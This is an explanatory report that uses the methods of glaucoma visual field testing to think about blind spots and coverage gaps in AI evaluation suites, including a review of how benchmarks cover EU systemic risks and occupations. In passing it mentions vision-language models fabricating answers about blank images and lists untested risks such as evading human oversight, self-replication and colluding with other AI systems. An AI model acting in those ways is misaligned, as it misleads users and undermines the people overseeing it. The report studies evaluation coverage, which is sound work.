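# Mapping blind spots in AI evaluation with the methods of visual field testing

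## Visual field testing and what a blind spot means in AI evaluation

Perimetry, or visual field testing, is an eye examination that maps what a person can see while looking steadily at one point. It is the main way of assessing vision loss in glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve and destroys sight in patches, often long before the patient notices. A machine shows small lights one at a time at known positions, and a computer records which ones the patient reports seeing.

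People who test artificial intelligence (AI) models, the trained systems behind products such as chatbots, face a similar problem. They give a model many tasks, record its successes and failures, and want to know where it is weak and what they have forgotten to test. Both the model's weaknesses and the gaps in testing are called "blind spots". Perimetry helps to distinguish the two, because in an eye clinic nobody confuses the places where a patient is blind with the places nobody has tested.

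### A perimetry session

The visual field is everything an eye can see while it looks steadily at one point. *Visual Field Testing*, a University of Iowa tutorial by Carroll and Johnson, puts its normal extent at about 100 degrees towards the temple, 60 towards the nose, 60 upwards and 70 downwards. In daylight, sensitivity peaks at the centre of gaze and falls towards the edge. The National Academies' *Visual Field Assessment and Disability Evaluation* (2025) describes the field as a "hill of vision surrounded by a sea of blindness", an image that goes back to the perimetrist Harry Traquair.

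In static perimetry, the usual form in glaucoma care, the lights stay at fixed positions and vary in brightness. The examiner patches one eye, puts a correcting lens in front of the other if it needs one, and seats the patient with chin on a rest before a white, evenly lit bowl. The open eye sits near the centre of the bowl, so every point on the inner surface is equally far away. The patient must keep looking at a mark in the middle for several minutes, because a position in the bowl corresponds to a position on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, only while the gaze holds still. If the eye wanders, the next light lands on a different part of the retina and the computer records the answer at the wrong location.

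A light then appears somewhere in the bowl for 200 milliseconds. It is usually 0.43 degrees across, roughly the size of a full moon. The patient presses a button if they see it, and then another light appears somewhere else. The computer returns to each position with brighter or dimmer lights until it can estimate the threshold there, which is the brightness at which the patient sees the light half the time. Thresholds are measured in decibels of dimming, where 0 is the brightest light the machine can produce and a higher number means a fainter light and a more sensitive eye. The positions form a grid, such as the common 24-2 grid of 54 points.

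After the test, the machine prints a page showing the threshold at each tested position as a number, laid out as the positions lie in the field. Beside the numbers is a greyscale picture in which darker means less sensitive. The picture is smoother than the data because the computer interpolates between the tested points. Carroll and Johnson warn that the shading can also mislead, because it depends on where the machine puts the cut-offs between greys. Another map subtracts the average for healthy people of the same age from each threshold. Yet another corrects for loss across the whole field, such as that caused by a cataract, so that a local loss underneath can show.

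A scotoma is an area of the visual field where sensitivity is reduced or absent. Every healthy eye has one because the optic nerve leaves the eye through a small disc that has no light-sensitive cells, so light falling on the disc goes unseen however bright it is. This natural blind spot lies about 15 degrees to the temple side of the centre of gaze. Carroll and Johnson give it an average diameter of 7.5 degrees, while Peli, Goldstein and Jung (2023), in *The Invisibility of Scotomas I*, describe an ellipse of about 5 by 7 degrees. The National Academies use "blind spot" for an area where the patient sees no light of any intensity, and "scotoma" for an area where the patient misses lights expected to be visible there.

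The printed map also has an outer edge, set by the test. The 24-2 grid covers roughly the central 24 degrees, and most diagnostic tests stay within 30, where the nerve cells that carry the signal out of the retina are most concentrated. A scotoma 50 degrees out towards the temple would not appear on such a printout.

### Why the patient cannot simply say where it is

You can find your natural blind spot by closing one eye, looking straight ahead with the other, and moving a finger slowly outwards through the region 15 degrees to the side. Part of the finger disappears, but, as Peli and colleagues point out, no hole or outline appears in its place.

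People with eye disease can also be unaware of their blind spots. In *How Does Glaucoma Look?*, Crabb, Smith and colleagues (2013) tested 50 people with glaucomatous field loss in both eyes and asked them which of six versions of an outdoor scene came closest to their own view. None chose the version with black patches or the one with a black tunnel, which are the pictures that leaflets about glaucoma typically print. Twenty-seven chose blurred patches, 8 chose missing patches, and 13 (26%) chose the unaltered photograph and said they were completely unaware of any loss. Those 13 had milder loss on average, but the groups overlapped considerably, and some patients with similar damage reported quite different views.

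*Lateral modulation of orientation perception in center-surround sinusoidal stimuli* summarises the usual explanation, filling-in, in which the visual system extends information from around the gap across it, so that a wall continues as wall. Peli and colleagues dispute this and propose that the brain drops the missing region and draws its edges together, which they call carving. Their best evidence is that a line running through a scotoma looks shorter than an equal line elsewhere, whereas filling-in should not change its apparent length. They also note that experimenters have demonstrated filling-in with plain colours, noise and repeating patterns, but that the only study they found of complex natural scenes concluded that it did not happen there. They limit the carving account to damage at or above the retinal ganglion cells, so filling-in may still explain other kinds of loss. The dispute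 hardly matters for testing, because on either account the patient sees an unbroken scene.

In *Illusory Stimuli Can Be Used to Identify Retinal Blind Spots*, Crossland, Dakin and Bex (2007) asked eight patients with scotomas from retinal damage to look at a plain grey screen for 15 seconds and mark any area that was missing or irregular. None of them found one, including the four who did not report filling-in in daily life. The researchers then showed flickering noise for 15 seconds, followed by the grey screen again. This time six of the eight saw a twinkling or misty patch and could trace its edge. Their tracings agreed well with maps made by microperimetry, a form of perimetry that tracks the retina itself. The sample was small, and the researchers thought the method too insensitive for screening.

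AI models can also give no sign of what they are missing. *To See or To Please* (2026) replaced real images with blank ones and found that vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, still committed to fabricated answers, at rates between 1.1% and 99.4%. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) reports a similar fault in medical imaging, where it could do harm. The parallel with filling-in is loose, because a blank image is missing input on a single question, while a scotoma is a lasting loss at one place. But an evaluator has the same reason as an eye clinic to present known stimuli and count the answers.

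### Coverage gaps and model gaps

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators run on many models to compare them. An evaluation suite is the collection of benchmarks and other tests that they run on a model. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) notes that any benchmark result holds for a particular distribution of test items, and that how well the result generalizes to other items is uncertain. The headline result is also usually an average. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) cites a mathematics benchmark result with an overall score of 54% and topic scores ranging from 27% to 74%.

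Researchers who write of blind spots often mean a weakness in the model. For Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, a blindspot is a coherent set of images, one that a person could describe in a phrase such as "zebras with people", on which a classifier does significantly worse. In symbols, given a classifier f, a labelled dataset D and a measure of performance p, a blindspot is a coherent subset Ψ of D for which

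p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D∖Ψ),

where D∖Ψ is the rest of the dataset. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) uses the phrase in a related way, for tasks that people solve easily and current models find difficult. A better name for this fault is a model gap: a kind of task at which a model does badly, whether or not anyone has tested it.

The other fault is a coverage gap in the suite, meaning a kind of task or behaviour that the suite does not test, or hardly tests. Bohacek and colleagues make the same distinction, between "model gaps" and "benchmark gaps". The distinction matters because Ψ in the formula above is a subset of D, so a search for blindspots in that sense can find only weaknesses on images that somebody has already collected and labelled.

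Suppose a medical practice wants a model for office work and relies on a suite of 800 items. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of task | Items in the suite | Model's true accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up invoices | 500 | 95% | None |
| Reading dates on scanned forms | 300 | 40% | Model gap |
| Summarising letters in Portuguese | 0 | 93% | Coverage gap |
| Spotting that two prescribed drugs clash | 0 | 35% | Both |

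The model scores 74% on the suite. The breakdown shows that it does poorly on scanned forms, so the practice knows not to use it for them. The suite doesn't test Portuguese letters, which the model would have handled well, so the practice only misses an opportunity there. Drug clashes, also untested, are the dangerous case, because the model misses about two in three and the suite's results would be the same if it missed all of them or none. A buyer who reads 74% as a general grade will assume, without noticing, that it applies to drug clashes too, much as the brain fills in a scotoma with the wall around it.

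In the method of Bohacek and colleagues, a model's score on a concept is a weighted average over the test items that involve the concept, and the score is undefined if there are no such items. This is the right way to record an empty cell, because a zero would imply a failure nobody has observed, and leaving the row out would hide the gap. Puchert, Poonam and colleagues (2023), in *LLMMaps*, had earlier charted accuracy in each subfield as bars and the number of questions behind it as dots, so that a reader can distinguish subfields where a model is weak from those that are thinly tested. But a subject missing from the list of subfields does not appear on the chart. To see that kind of gap, an evaluator needs a list drawn up independently of the tests. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) took this approach by specifying a taxonomy in advance, implementing part of it, and devoting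 a section to what was missing.

### The comparison, part by part

| Perimetry | AI evaluation | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | Model | An eye has a centre of gaze from which to measure positions; a model has none |
| Perimeter and its test grid | Evaluation suite | Clinics share a few standard grids; suites differ from one evaluator to the next |
| Position in the visual field | Kind of task | Positions have coordinates in degrees; tasks have no agreed map |
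| Brightness of the light (dimmer is harder) | Difficulty of the task | Brightness has a physical unit; difficulty depends on who attempts the task |
| Light the patient does not see | Task the model fails | A tired patient can miss a visible light; a faulty answer key can fail a correct answer |
| Scotoma | Model gap | A scotoma has a measurable width |
| Part of the field the grid does not reach | Coverage gap | The visual field has a known outer edge |
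| Printed map | Scores for each kind of task | Neighbouring points on the map are neighbours in the eye |

The left and middle columns come from separate literatures, ophthalmology and AI evaluation, and this report pairs them. A search of preprints and the web in December 2026 found no published method that applies perimetry as a whole to AI evaluation. In the other direction, *RLPeri* (2024) uses machine learning to shorten the eye test, and judges the result by how many lights the patient is shown and how closely the reconstructed field matches the true one.

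Several studies have applied part of the visual field testing method to AI models. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) compared three 2024 models with healthy people on 51 clinical and psychological vision tests. It used the clinical rule that a score more than two standard deviations below the healthy mean counts as an impairment. On the 50 tests where this rule could be applied, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each showed 18 impairments and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed 16, mostly in judging simple things such as length, orientation and overlap. The results give a profile across tests but, unlike a visual field map, don't assign positions to the impairments.

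*CIVET* (Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest equivalent to a perimeter. It divided an image into a 9 by 9 grid, placed each of 72 simple objects in every cell, and asked vision-language models about the object's properties. LLaVA-NeXT 13B, an open model, named the shape correctly 83% and 90% of the time in the two top corners, and 100% of the time in almost every cell of the bottom part. *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models copy out a grid of coloured cells as numbers and mapped the errors. It also tested the vision encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for the rest of the model, and found weak areas that stayed at the same positions whatever the size of the grid. Both papers map scotomas in a fairly literal sense, but the maps only cover positions in a picture, and a model that reads a top corner badly could be strong or weak at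 any kind of task.

One informal test goes further by testing positions in a subject matter. *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?* (Willison, 2025) describes an experiment in which a writer called henry asked language models whether the point at a given latitude and longitude was land or water, repeated the question across the globe, and plotted the models' confidence as a world map. The coordinates are real and the distances between points are meaningful, though the question is the same at every point.

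## How a fixed grid of test points finds or misses a blind area

A test grid can miss a scotoma that lies outside the region it covers or between its points. Clinics accept both risks because a patient can concentrate for only a few minutes. They reduce the risks by putting the points where disease usually damages vision.

### Where the points go

Testing the whole visual field with a fine, even grid would take hours. If we treat the field as a flat ellipse 160 degrees wide and 130 high, it holds about 450 points at a spacing of 6 degrees, or about 4,000 at 2 degrees. De Moraes, Hood and colleagues (2017), in *24-2 Visual Fields Miss Central Defects Shown on 10-2 Tests*, recorded a median test time of 5.4 minutes for the 68 points of the 10-2 grid. At that pace, 4,000 points would take more than five hours per eye.

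The standard grids stay within the central 30 degrees. According to *The value of visual field testing in the era of advanced imaging* (2017), early studies suggested that most significant defects occur there. Heijl, Patella and Bengtsson (2021), in *Excellent Perimetry*, a handbook by the developers of the Humphrey perimeter, add that few glaucoma patients have damage in the outer field alone. Healthy people also differ a good deal from one another in the outer field, so a low reading there is hard to interpret.

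The 24-2 is a shorter version of an older 76-point grid, the 30-2. It omits the 30-2's outer ring except for the two points furthest towards the nose, a side of the field where glaucoma often does its early damage. Heijl and colleagues report that the shorter test loses little diagnostic information and produces fewer false defects caused by the eyelid or the correcting lens. The rows nearest the horizontal midline run 3 degrees above and below it. Glaucoma tends to damage nerve fibre bundles that stay on one side of that line, so a difference between the two rows is often a sign of the disease.

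Even spacing leaves the centre thinly covered. Only 12 of the 54 points lie within 10 degrees of the centre of gaze, and 4 within 8 degrees. That small central area contains about 30% of the retina's ganglion cells and supplies more than half of the primary visual cortex. Khawaja, in a note for the European Glaucoma Society, counts two points in the part of the central retina most vulnerable to glaucoma. The 10-2 grid places all 68 of its points within the central 10 degrees, 2 degrees apart, so it cannot show the arc-shaped scotomas and losses towards the nose that are typical of glaucoma further out.

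### How often each grid misses damage

De Moraes and colleagues compared the two grids in 775 eyes of 497 patients, who took both tests on the same day. They counted a result as abnormal if three adjacent points on one side of the horizontal midline were clearly less sensitive than in healthy people of the same age. Patients classed as "suspects" had a damaged-looking optic nerve, while those with ocular hypertension had high eye pressure but a healthy-looking nerve.

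| Group | Eyes | Normal on 24-2 | Of these, abnormal on 10-2 | Abnormal on 24-2 | Of these, normal on 10-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early glaucoma | 364 | 26 | 16 (61.5%) | 338 | 57 (17%) |
| Suspects | 303 | 200 | 79 (39.5%) | 103 | 40 (39%) |
| Ocular hypertension | 108 | 79 | 28 (35%) | 29 | 14 (48%) |

The 61.5% figure is based on only 26 eyes. The researchers sorted eyes into groups by a different rule, based on summary statistics for the whole 24-2, and only eyes with an abnormal 24-2 by that rule entered the early glaucoma group. A clinic would therefore probably not have sent those 26 patients home as healthy. In the group as a whole, at least one of the two tests flagged 354 eyes, of which the 24-2 missed 16 and the 10-2 missed 57. All 57 had damage outside the central 10 degrees.

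The results for the suspects are more worrying, because a normal 24-2 could delay their treatment. False alarms alone would not explain 79 abnormal results out of 200, because the same rule flagged the 10-2 results of only 14 out of 301 healthy eyes (4.6%). At that rate, about 9 in 200 would be false alarms.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found a lower miss rate. Traynis, De Moraes and Raza (2014), in *Prevalence and Nature of Early Glaucomatous Defects in the Central 10°*, tested 100 eyes and scored the upper and lower halves of each field separately. Of the halves that looked normal on the 24-2, 16% were abnormal on the 10-2. Jung, Ryu and colleagues (2021), in *Simultaneously performed combined 24-2 and 10-2 visual field tests in glaucoma*, cite the same study as finding that about 20% of abnormal 24-2 results were normal on the 10-2. That fits the other percentages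 Traynis and colleagues report. If 118 of the 200 halves were abnormal on the 24-2, 106 were abnormal on the 10-2, and 13 of those 106 were abnormal only on the 10-2, then 93 were abnormal on both tests, and the other 25 of the 118 (21%) were normal on the 10-2.

All these rates depend on the rule for calling a result abnormal, and a grid with 68 central points has many more chances than one with 12 to produce three adjacent abnormal points. A fair comparison therefore has to hold the false alarm rate equal. West and colleagues did this in a 2021 study, reviewed by the American Academy of Ophthalmology, that compared the 12 central points of the 24-2 with the 10-2 in 97 patients and 65 healthy people. Physician's Weekly reports that the 24-2 detected significantly more of the patients on three of the four criteria, and that the researchers saw little evidence that the 10-2 revealed additional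 central defects. The patients already had early damage on the 24-2, though, so the study is weaker evidence about people whose 24-2 is normal.

Retinal scans offer some evidence that the additional defects are real. Hood, Tsamis and colleagues (2019), in *Structure-Function Agreement Is Better Than Commonly Thought in Eyes With Early Glaucoma*, looked for places where poor sensitivity coincided with thinning of the retina's nerve layers. They found a match in 34 of 53 eyes with early glaucoma using the 24-2 alone, 41 using the 10-2 alone and 47 using both. In 45 healthy eyes they found only one or two matches, whichever grid they used. The evidence is partly circular because the doctors who made the diagnoses had seen both field tests and the scans. The healthy volunteers were also about 30 years younger on average than the patients.

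WuDunn, Takusagawa and colleagues reviewed 21 studies for the American Academy of Ophthalmology in *Central Visual Field Testing in Early Glaucoma* (2024) and concluded that the evidence did not support giving everyone with early glaucoma a 10-2 test. They saw a case for it in patients with a repeatable central defect on the 24-2 or thinning on a scan. Heijl and colleagues warn against alternating between the two grids from visit to visit, because having fewer results from each grid makes it harder to tell how fast a patient is losing sight.

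### Adding a few points at the centre

The 24-2C grid keeps the 54 points of the 24-2 and adds 10 within the central 10 degrees, at places where glaucoma often does damage. Jin, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Advancements in Visual Field Testing*, reviewed eight studies of the 24-2C and found mixed results when it was compared with the 24-2. In one direct comparison, the 24-2C showed additional clusters of central damage in 2 of 64 cases (3.1%), and the overall difference was not statistically significant. Another study counted a median of 17.5 abnormal central points on the 24-2C and 12 on the 24-2. But the 24-2C has 22 central points and the 24-2 has 12, so the same damage should produce a higher count on the 24-2C.

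The 10-2 still detects more central defects than the 24-2C. In a study of people with glaucoma or suspected glaucoma, the 10-2 found them in 58 eyes and the 24-2C in 42. The 24-2C's ten extra points add about half a minute to the 24-2 when both use the same fast testing method. The larger time savings in the review come from comparing a 24-2C that used the fast method with a 24-2 that used a slower one.

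An uneven grid can also find central defects without many more points. The G1 program of the Octopus, another perimeter, has 59 points, 17 of them in the central area. In *Detection of central visual field defects in early glaucomatous eyes*, Roberti, Manni and colleagues (2017) tested it on 41 eyes with early glaucoma and no central defect on the 24-2. The 10-2 found a central defect in 33 of them and the G1 in 23. The G1 took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 11.1 for the 24-2 and 10-2 together. The study had no healthy comparison group, so it cannot show how many of those findings were false alarms.

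### The chance of hitting a scotoma

A simple calculation shows how large a scotoma must be before a grid is likely to hit it. Take a square grid with points 6 degrees apart and drop a round scotoma of radius r on it at random. The scotoma contains a particular test point exactly when its centre lands within r of that point. So draw a disc of radius r around every point. Each point has a square of 6 by 6 degrees to itself, and as long as r is no more than 3 degrees the discs do not overlap. The chance of a hit is then the share of the square that the disc covers:

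P(hit) = πr² / 36

Above a radius of 3 degrees the discs overlap, and the calculation has to subtract the overlap. A hit becomes certain when the discs reach the middle of the square, which is 3√2, or about 4.2 degrees, from each corner and further from the test points than anywhere else in the square. For the 2-degree spacing of the 10-2, the same reasoning gives a hit probability of πr²/4 up to a radius of 1 degree, and certainty from about 1.4 degrees.

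| Radius of scotoma | Chance of containing a point, 6-degree grid | Chance of containing a point, 2-degree grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| 1.5° | 0.20 | 1 |
| 2° | 0.35 | 1 |
| 3° | 0.79 | 1 |
| 3.5° | 0.93 | 1 |
| 4° | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4.25° | 1 | 1 |

One bad point is weak evidence, because patients sometimes miss a light they could have seen or press the button when they saw nothing. De Moraes and colleagues therefore required three adjacent bad points, which makes the spacing matter much more. On the 6-degree grid of the 24-2, a round scotoma can contain three adjacent points only if its radius is at least 4.2 degrees, the same radius at which it is certain to contain one. It is certain to contain three, wherever it falls, only from about 6.7 degrees. On the 2-degree grid of the 10-2, the corresponding figures are 1.4 and 2.2 degrees. If patients answered perfectly, a round scotoma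 with a radius of 3 degrees that lies within the central 10 degrees, entirely above or below the horizontal midline, would always satisfy the rule on the 10-2 and never on the 24-2. This may explain a good part of the gap that De Moraes and colleagues found.

Sensitivity usually falls off gradually towards the middle of a real scotoma, so a point near its edge may test as normal. Some scotomas lie partly outside the grid. Many are arcs, and a long thin arc can pass between test points where a round patch of the same area would cover at least one. The calculation also ignores the small width of the light and assumes that a scotoma is equally likely to occur at every position, which is not true in glaucoma.

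A reading at one point is also only a rough guide to the area around it. *Mapping Glaucoma Patients' 30-2 and 10-2 Visual Fields Reveals Clusters* (Asaoka, 2014) studied 128 patients, most of them with fairly advanced glaucoma. It compared each of the four innermost points of the 30-2, which the 24-2 shares, with the average of the 17 points of the 10-2 in the same quarter of the field. The single point accounted for 32% to 56% of the variation in that average. The error can overstate or understate the loss of vision. One patient looked almost completely blind on the 24-2, but the 10-2 showed a considerable area of working vision.

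Phu, Wang and Kalloniatis (2026), in *Volumetric Analysis of Perimetry Tests to Guide Central Testing*, describe the same problem for maps that interpolate a surface between the tested points. The surface overestimates vision where a deep, steep-sided scotoma lies between two points with good vision, and underestimates it where an area of good vision lies between two points with poor vision.

### Why the method does not scale to many axes

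The visual field can be mapped on two axes, horizontal and vertical, but mapping AI tasks may require many more, such as subject, language, length of the material, number of steps, and whether the task involves pictures. If an evaluator divides each of d such features into six levels, the grid has 6^d cells and needs at least one test item in each.

The chance of hitting a weakness also shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. A round weakness exactly as wide as the grid spacing covers a sixth of the range of every axis. In two dimensions, this is the scotoma of radius 3 degrees on the 6-degree grid. In d dimensions, the chance that it contains a grid point is the volume of a ball of radius ½, where the grid spacing is 1.

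| Number of axes | Cells at six levels each | Chance of hitting a weakness one step wide | Radius at which a hit is certain, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 216 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 0.16 | 1.12 |
| 18 | about 10^14 | 0.0000003 | 2.12 |

With 18 axes, an evaluator running a thousand items a second would need about 3,200 years to test one in every cell. Even this grid would almost always miss a weakness one step wide. A weakness would have to cover about 70% of the range of every axis for the grid to be certain to hit it. The calculation also simplifies the axes, since six levels are too few to represent a feature such as subject matter well.

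These numbers are for the worst case, in which the weakness is narrow along every axis. Many weaknesses will depend on only a few features. If a model fails at all legal questions in Portuguese, whatever their length or format, only two features have to coincide. With six equally common levels of each, 1 task in 36 meets both conditions, however many other axes there are, and 100 tasks picked at random have a 94% chance of including at least one. If three features have to coincide, the chance falls to 37%, and with five it is about 1%. The evaluator also could not tell from one failure among 100 tasks which features caused it. The number of tasks needed therefore depends on how many features act together, and the scores may vary in fewer independent directions than there are axes on the list.

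A fixed grid works for testing the visual field because the field has only two dimensions and ophthalmologists know roughly where glaucoma causes damage. An even grid over two dimensions needs hundreds or thousands of points, and knowing where the disease causes damage lets them cut that to 54. CIVET, the test that moved simple objects around a picture, could fill all 81 cells of its grid because it also varied position along only two axes. For tasks with many axes, an evaluator has to rely much more on knowing where to look, or on adding points during the test where early results look suspicious.

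That knowledge can be wrong. Jin and colleagues note that doctors traditionally believed glaucoma damages peripheral vision before central vision, yet up to 28% of patients with early glaucoma have defects within 5 degrees of the centre. A grid with four points in that region would have given doctors little evidence against the belief. Similarly, an evaluator who concentrates on the kinds of task that earlier models failed may miss a new model's failures on other tasks.

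## Checking evaluation suites against lists of risks and jobs

An evaluator can list the kinds of task that matter and count the test items that belong to each, even without a grid covering every possible task. Each category on the list replaces a position on the grid, and a category with no items is a coverage gap. The method needs no distances between tasks, so the number of axes does not matter. But the result depends heavily on who wrote the list and how well the items fit its categories.

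### How the count works

The evaluator first chooses a list that is independent of the tests, such as a law or a register of occupations. Even such a list reflects the priorities of the people who wrote it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, names four risks that developers must assess. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the negotiators disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to matters such as fundamental rights, and the final list of four risks hardly mentions rights. An evaluator who checks a suite against that list will not find out whether the suite tests for breaches of privacy, for example.

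Someone then has to assign each item to a category. People can do this for a few hundred items. For hundreds of thousands, researchers use a language model and compare its labels with those of human experts on a sample. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the two labellers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A single kappa for the whole list can hide poor labelling of rare categories.

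Many items fit several categories. A task in which a model reads a patient's letter in Portuguese and books an appointment involves translation, health care and office administration. If the evaluator counts it under all three, one task makes three categories look tested, and the category totals exceed the number of items. If the evaluator allows only one label per item, the choice is partly arbitrary and the other two categories may look untested.

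### Benchmark questions and the EU's list of risks

The EU's Code is voluntary, but companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. They must assess at least the four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The Code also lists capabilities (things a model can do) and propensities (things it tends to do). *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, August 2025) counted how many public benchmark questions test each of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities.

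They reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, chose five of the benchmarks these companies report, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 expert-written questions. This gave them 194,955 questions in total. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, accounts for 59% of these, and BBQ, a test of social bias, for another 30%.

Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers tested three language models against those labels. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the full set. Its kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Judged against the experts' labels, roughly 22% of the capability labels it assigned were wrong, and it missed roughly 24% of those it should have assigned.

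| Capability or propensity | Questions | Largest contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact) | 104,640 | MMLU |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | BBQ |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | MMLU |
| Processing several media, such as text and images | 9,502 | MMLU |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 | BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks |
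| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | MMLU |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | MMLU |
| Autonomy | 5 | MMLU |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | None |
| Self-replication, self-improvement or self-modification | 0 | None |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 | None |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 | None |
| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI systems | 0 | None |

There is less testing than the large numbers suggest. Gemini labelled 88,648 MMLU questions as tests of hallucination, mostly because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. Only 738 questions with that label came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit falsehoods. The 6,649 MMLU questions under "several media" are text questions that mention something visual, such as a diagram described in words. Prandi and colleagues point out both problems, and also note that most of the 813 questions on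 misalignment with human values test knowledge of ethical theories.

Gemini labelled 1,852 questions from Humanity's Last Exam as tests of the tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and 1,852 as tests of hallucination. These counts also look doubtful because they match exactly, which the paper does not discuss. Gemini may have been applying the same set of labels to difficult questions.

The small numbers are also uncertain. If 17 questions in 194,955 concern CBRN weapons, a random sample of 597 would contain an average of 0.05 such questions, so the experts' sample could hardly show whether Gemini labels them correctly. A labeller that wrongly put 1 question in 5,000 into a category would create 39 false entries, more than the totals for CBRN and cyber offence. The zeros are more reliable. Gemini could have missed a few questions, but a multiple-choice exam is very unlikely to test whether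 a model can copy itself to another computer.

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the categories under the four risks and reported 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation and 0.4% for loss of control. They added up the category counts and divided by the number of questions, so a question with two relevant labels counts twice. The 0.4% represents 844 loss-of-control labels, of which 813 are for misalignment and 31 are for other categories.

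The result also depends on which benchmarks the researchers included. Their review found SecureBio, a set of biosecurity tests, in the documentation of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they did not include it in their six benchmarks. They also left out coding and mathematics tests. Developers commission further evaluations, often confidential, from organisations such as METR and Apollo. A zero for self-replication therefore means that these six benchmarks do not test it, though other evaluations may.

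### Tests of AI research and loss of control

Tests of AI research already existed when Prandi and colleagues counted none. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including MLE-Bench, which enters models in 75 machine-learning competitions, and RE-Bench, which sets seven research-engineering problems. Evaluators have since added others, such as PostTrainBench (2026), which gives a model a fixed time to improve a small language model's score on question-answering tests. MLS-Bench (2026) requires a model to devise better machine-learning methods and compares its results with those of human experts. All four score the work automatically.

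Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, started from the EU's four risks and looked for tests of each. Their Systemic Risk Index uses 1,188 items, less than 1% of the number in *Bench-2-CoP*, from 19 public benchmarks, and it has items for every risk. Because the legal categories are broad and most benchmarks test something narrow, the researchers linked each benchmark to a specific harm and then each harm to a risk. They rewrote the items in several ways, placed them in simulated workplace scenarios, and ran them on 18 models. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when the researchers counted only a model's worst result on each item.

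They acknowledge that coverage is uneven and that the index may represent some harms weakly or leave them out. Users may not notice these gaps. Of 21 people who tried the dashboard and filled in a questionnaire, 20 reported understanding what the score represented, but only 10 reported understanding what it did not represent.

### Agent benchmarks and the US labour market

A list of occupations can show whether evaluators test the work people might want AI to do. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, against all 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and what they involve. Agents are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser.

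The researchers took two lists from O\*NET. One sorts occupations into 23 job families, such as management or legal work, and the other has 41 detailed skills, such as getting information. They gave GPT-5 the text of each task with the whole list and asked it to pick every entry that applied.

Many benchmarks contain thousands of similar tasks, so the researchers labelled only a sample of tasks from each large one. They drew tasks in batches of five and stopped when coverage, the share of the list with at least one matching task, was growing by less than 0.1. This left 10,288 tasks. For 22 of the larger benchmarks, the sample is exactly 300 tasks, which suggests that sampling was also capped at that number.

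To check the rule, they shuffled the sampled tasks 500 times and applied it again each time. The rule stopped sampling after an average of 8 tasks on TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, and 815 on ColBench, which has more varied tasks. But they shuffled only tasks they had already drawn, so the check cannot show what the remaining tasks would have added. A random sample of 300 tasks has a 55% chance of missing a category that makes up 1 in 500 of a benchmark's tasks.

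The sampled tasks covered 56.5% of the job list and 85.4% of the skill list, which matches 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 skills. Computing and mathematics dominated, although they account for 7.6% of US employment. Management received 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although the researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. The 1.4% and 0.3% are shares of 19,179 examples, nearly twice the number of sampled tasks, probably because a task counts once for each job family it matches. If so, management has about 270 matches and legal work about 60.

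Human checkers agreed with about 90% of GPT-5's labels. The main text and the appendix describe this check differently but report similar agreement. An error rate of 10% would not change the finding about computing, but it could substantially change the count of 60 legal tasks, because even a few mislabeled computing tasks would add a lot to it. The sampling also affects the shares, since a benchmark of 16,833 tasks counts no more than one of 300.

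Wang and colleagues think evaluators have favoured work that is easy to describe in writing and to mark automatically. Programming meets both conditions, but much of management does not, because its aims are often unclear and its results can take a long time to appear.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), published since then, presents a benchmark for management and related work without automatic right answers. Its 615 questions come from 238 business-school cases in 18 disciplines. One asks whether a hospital should promote a brilliant clinician who clashes with its collaborative culture. The researchers turned each instructor's solution into a checklist, and a language model marked the answers against it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on average, GPT-5.4 87.2% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 81.6%. The best model met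 every criterion on only 49.6% of the questions. Scores varied much more between disciplines than between numerical and non-numerical questions.

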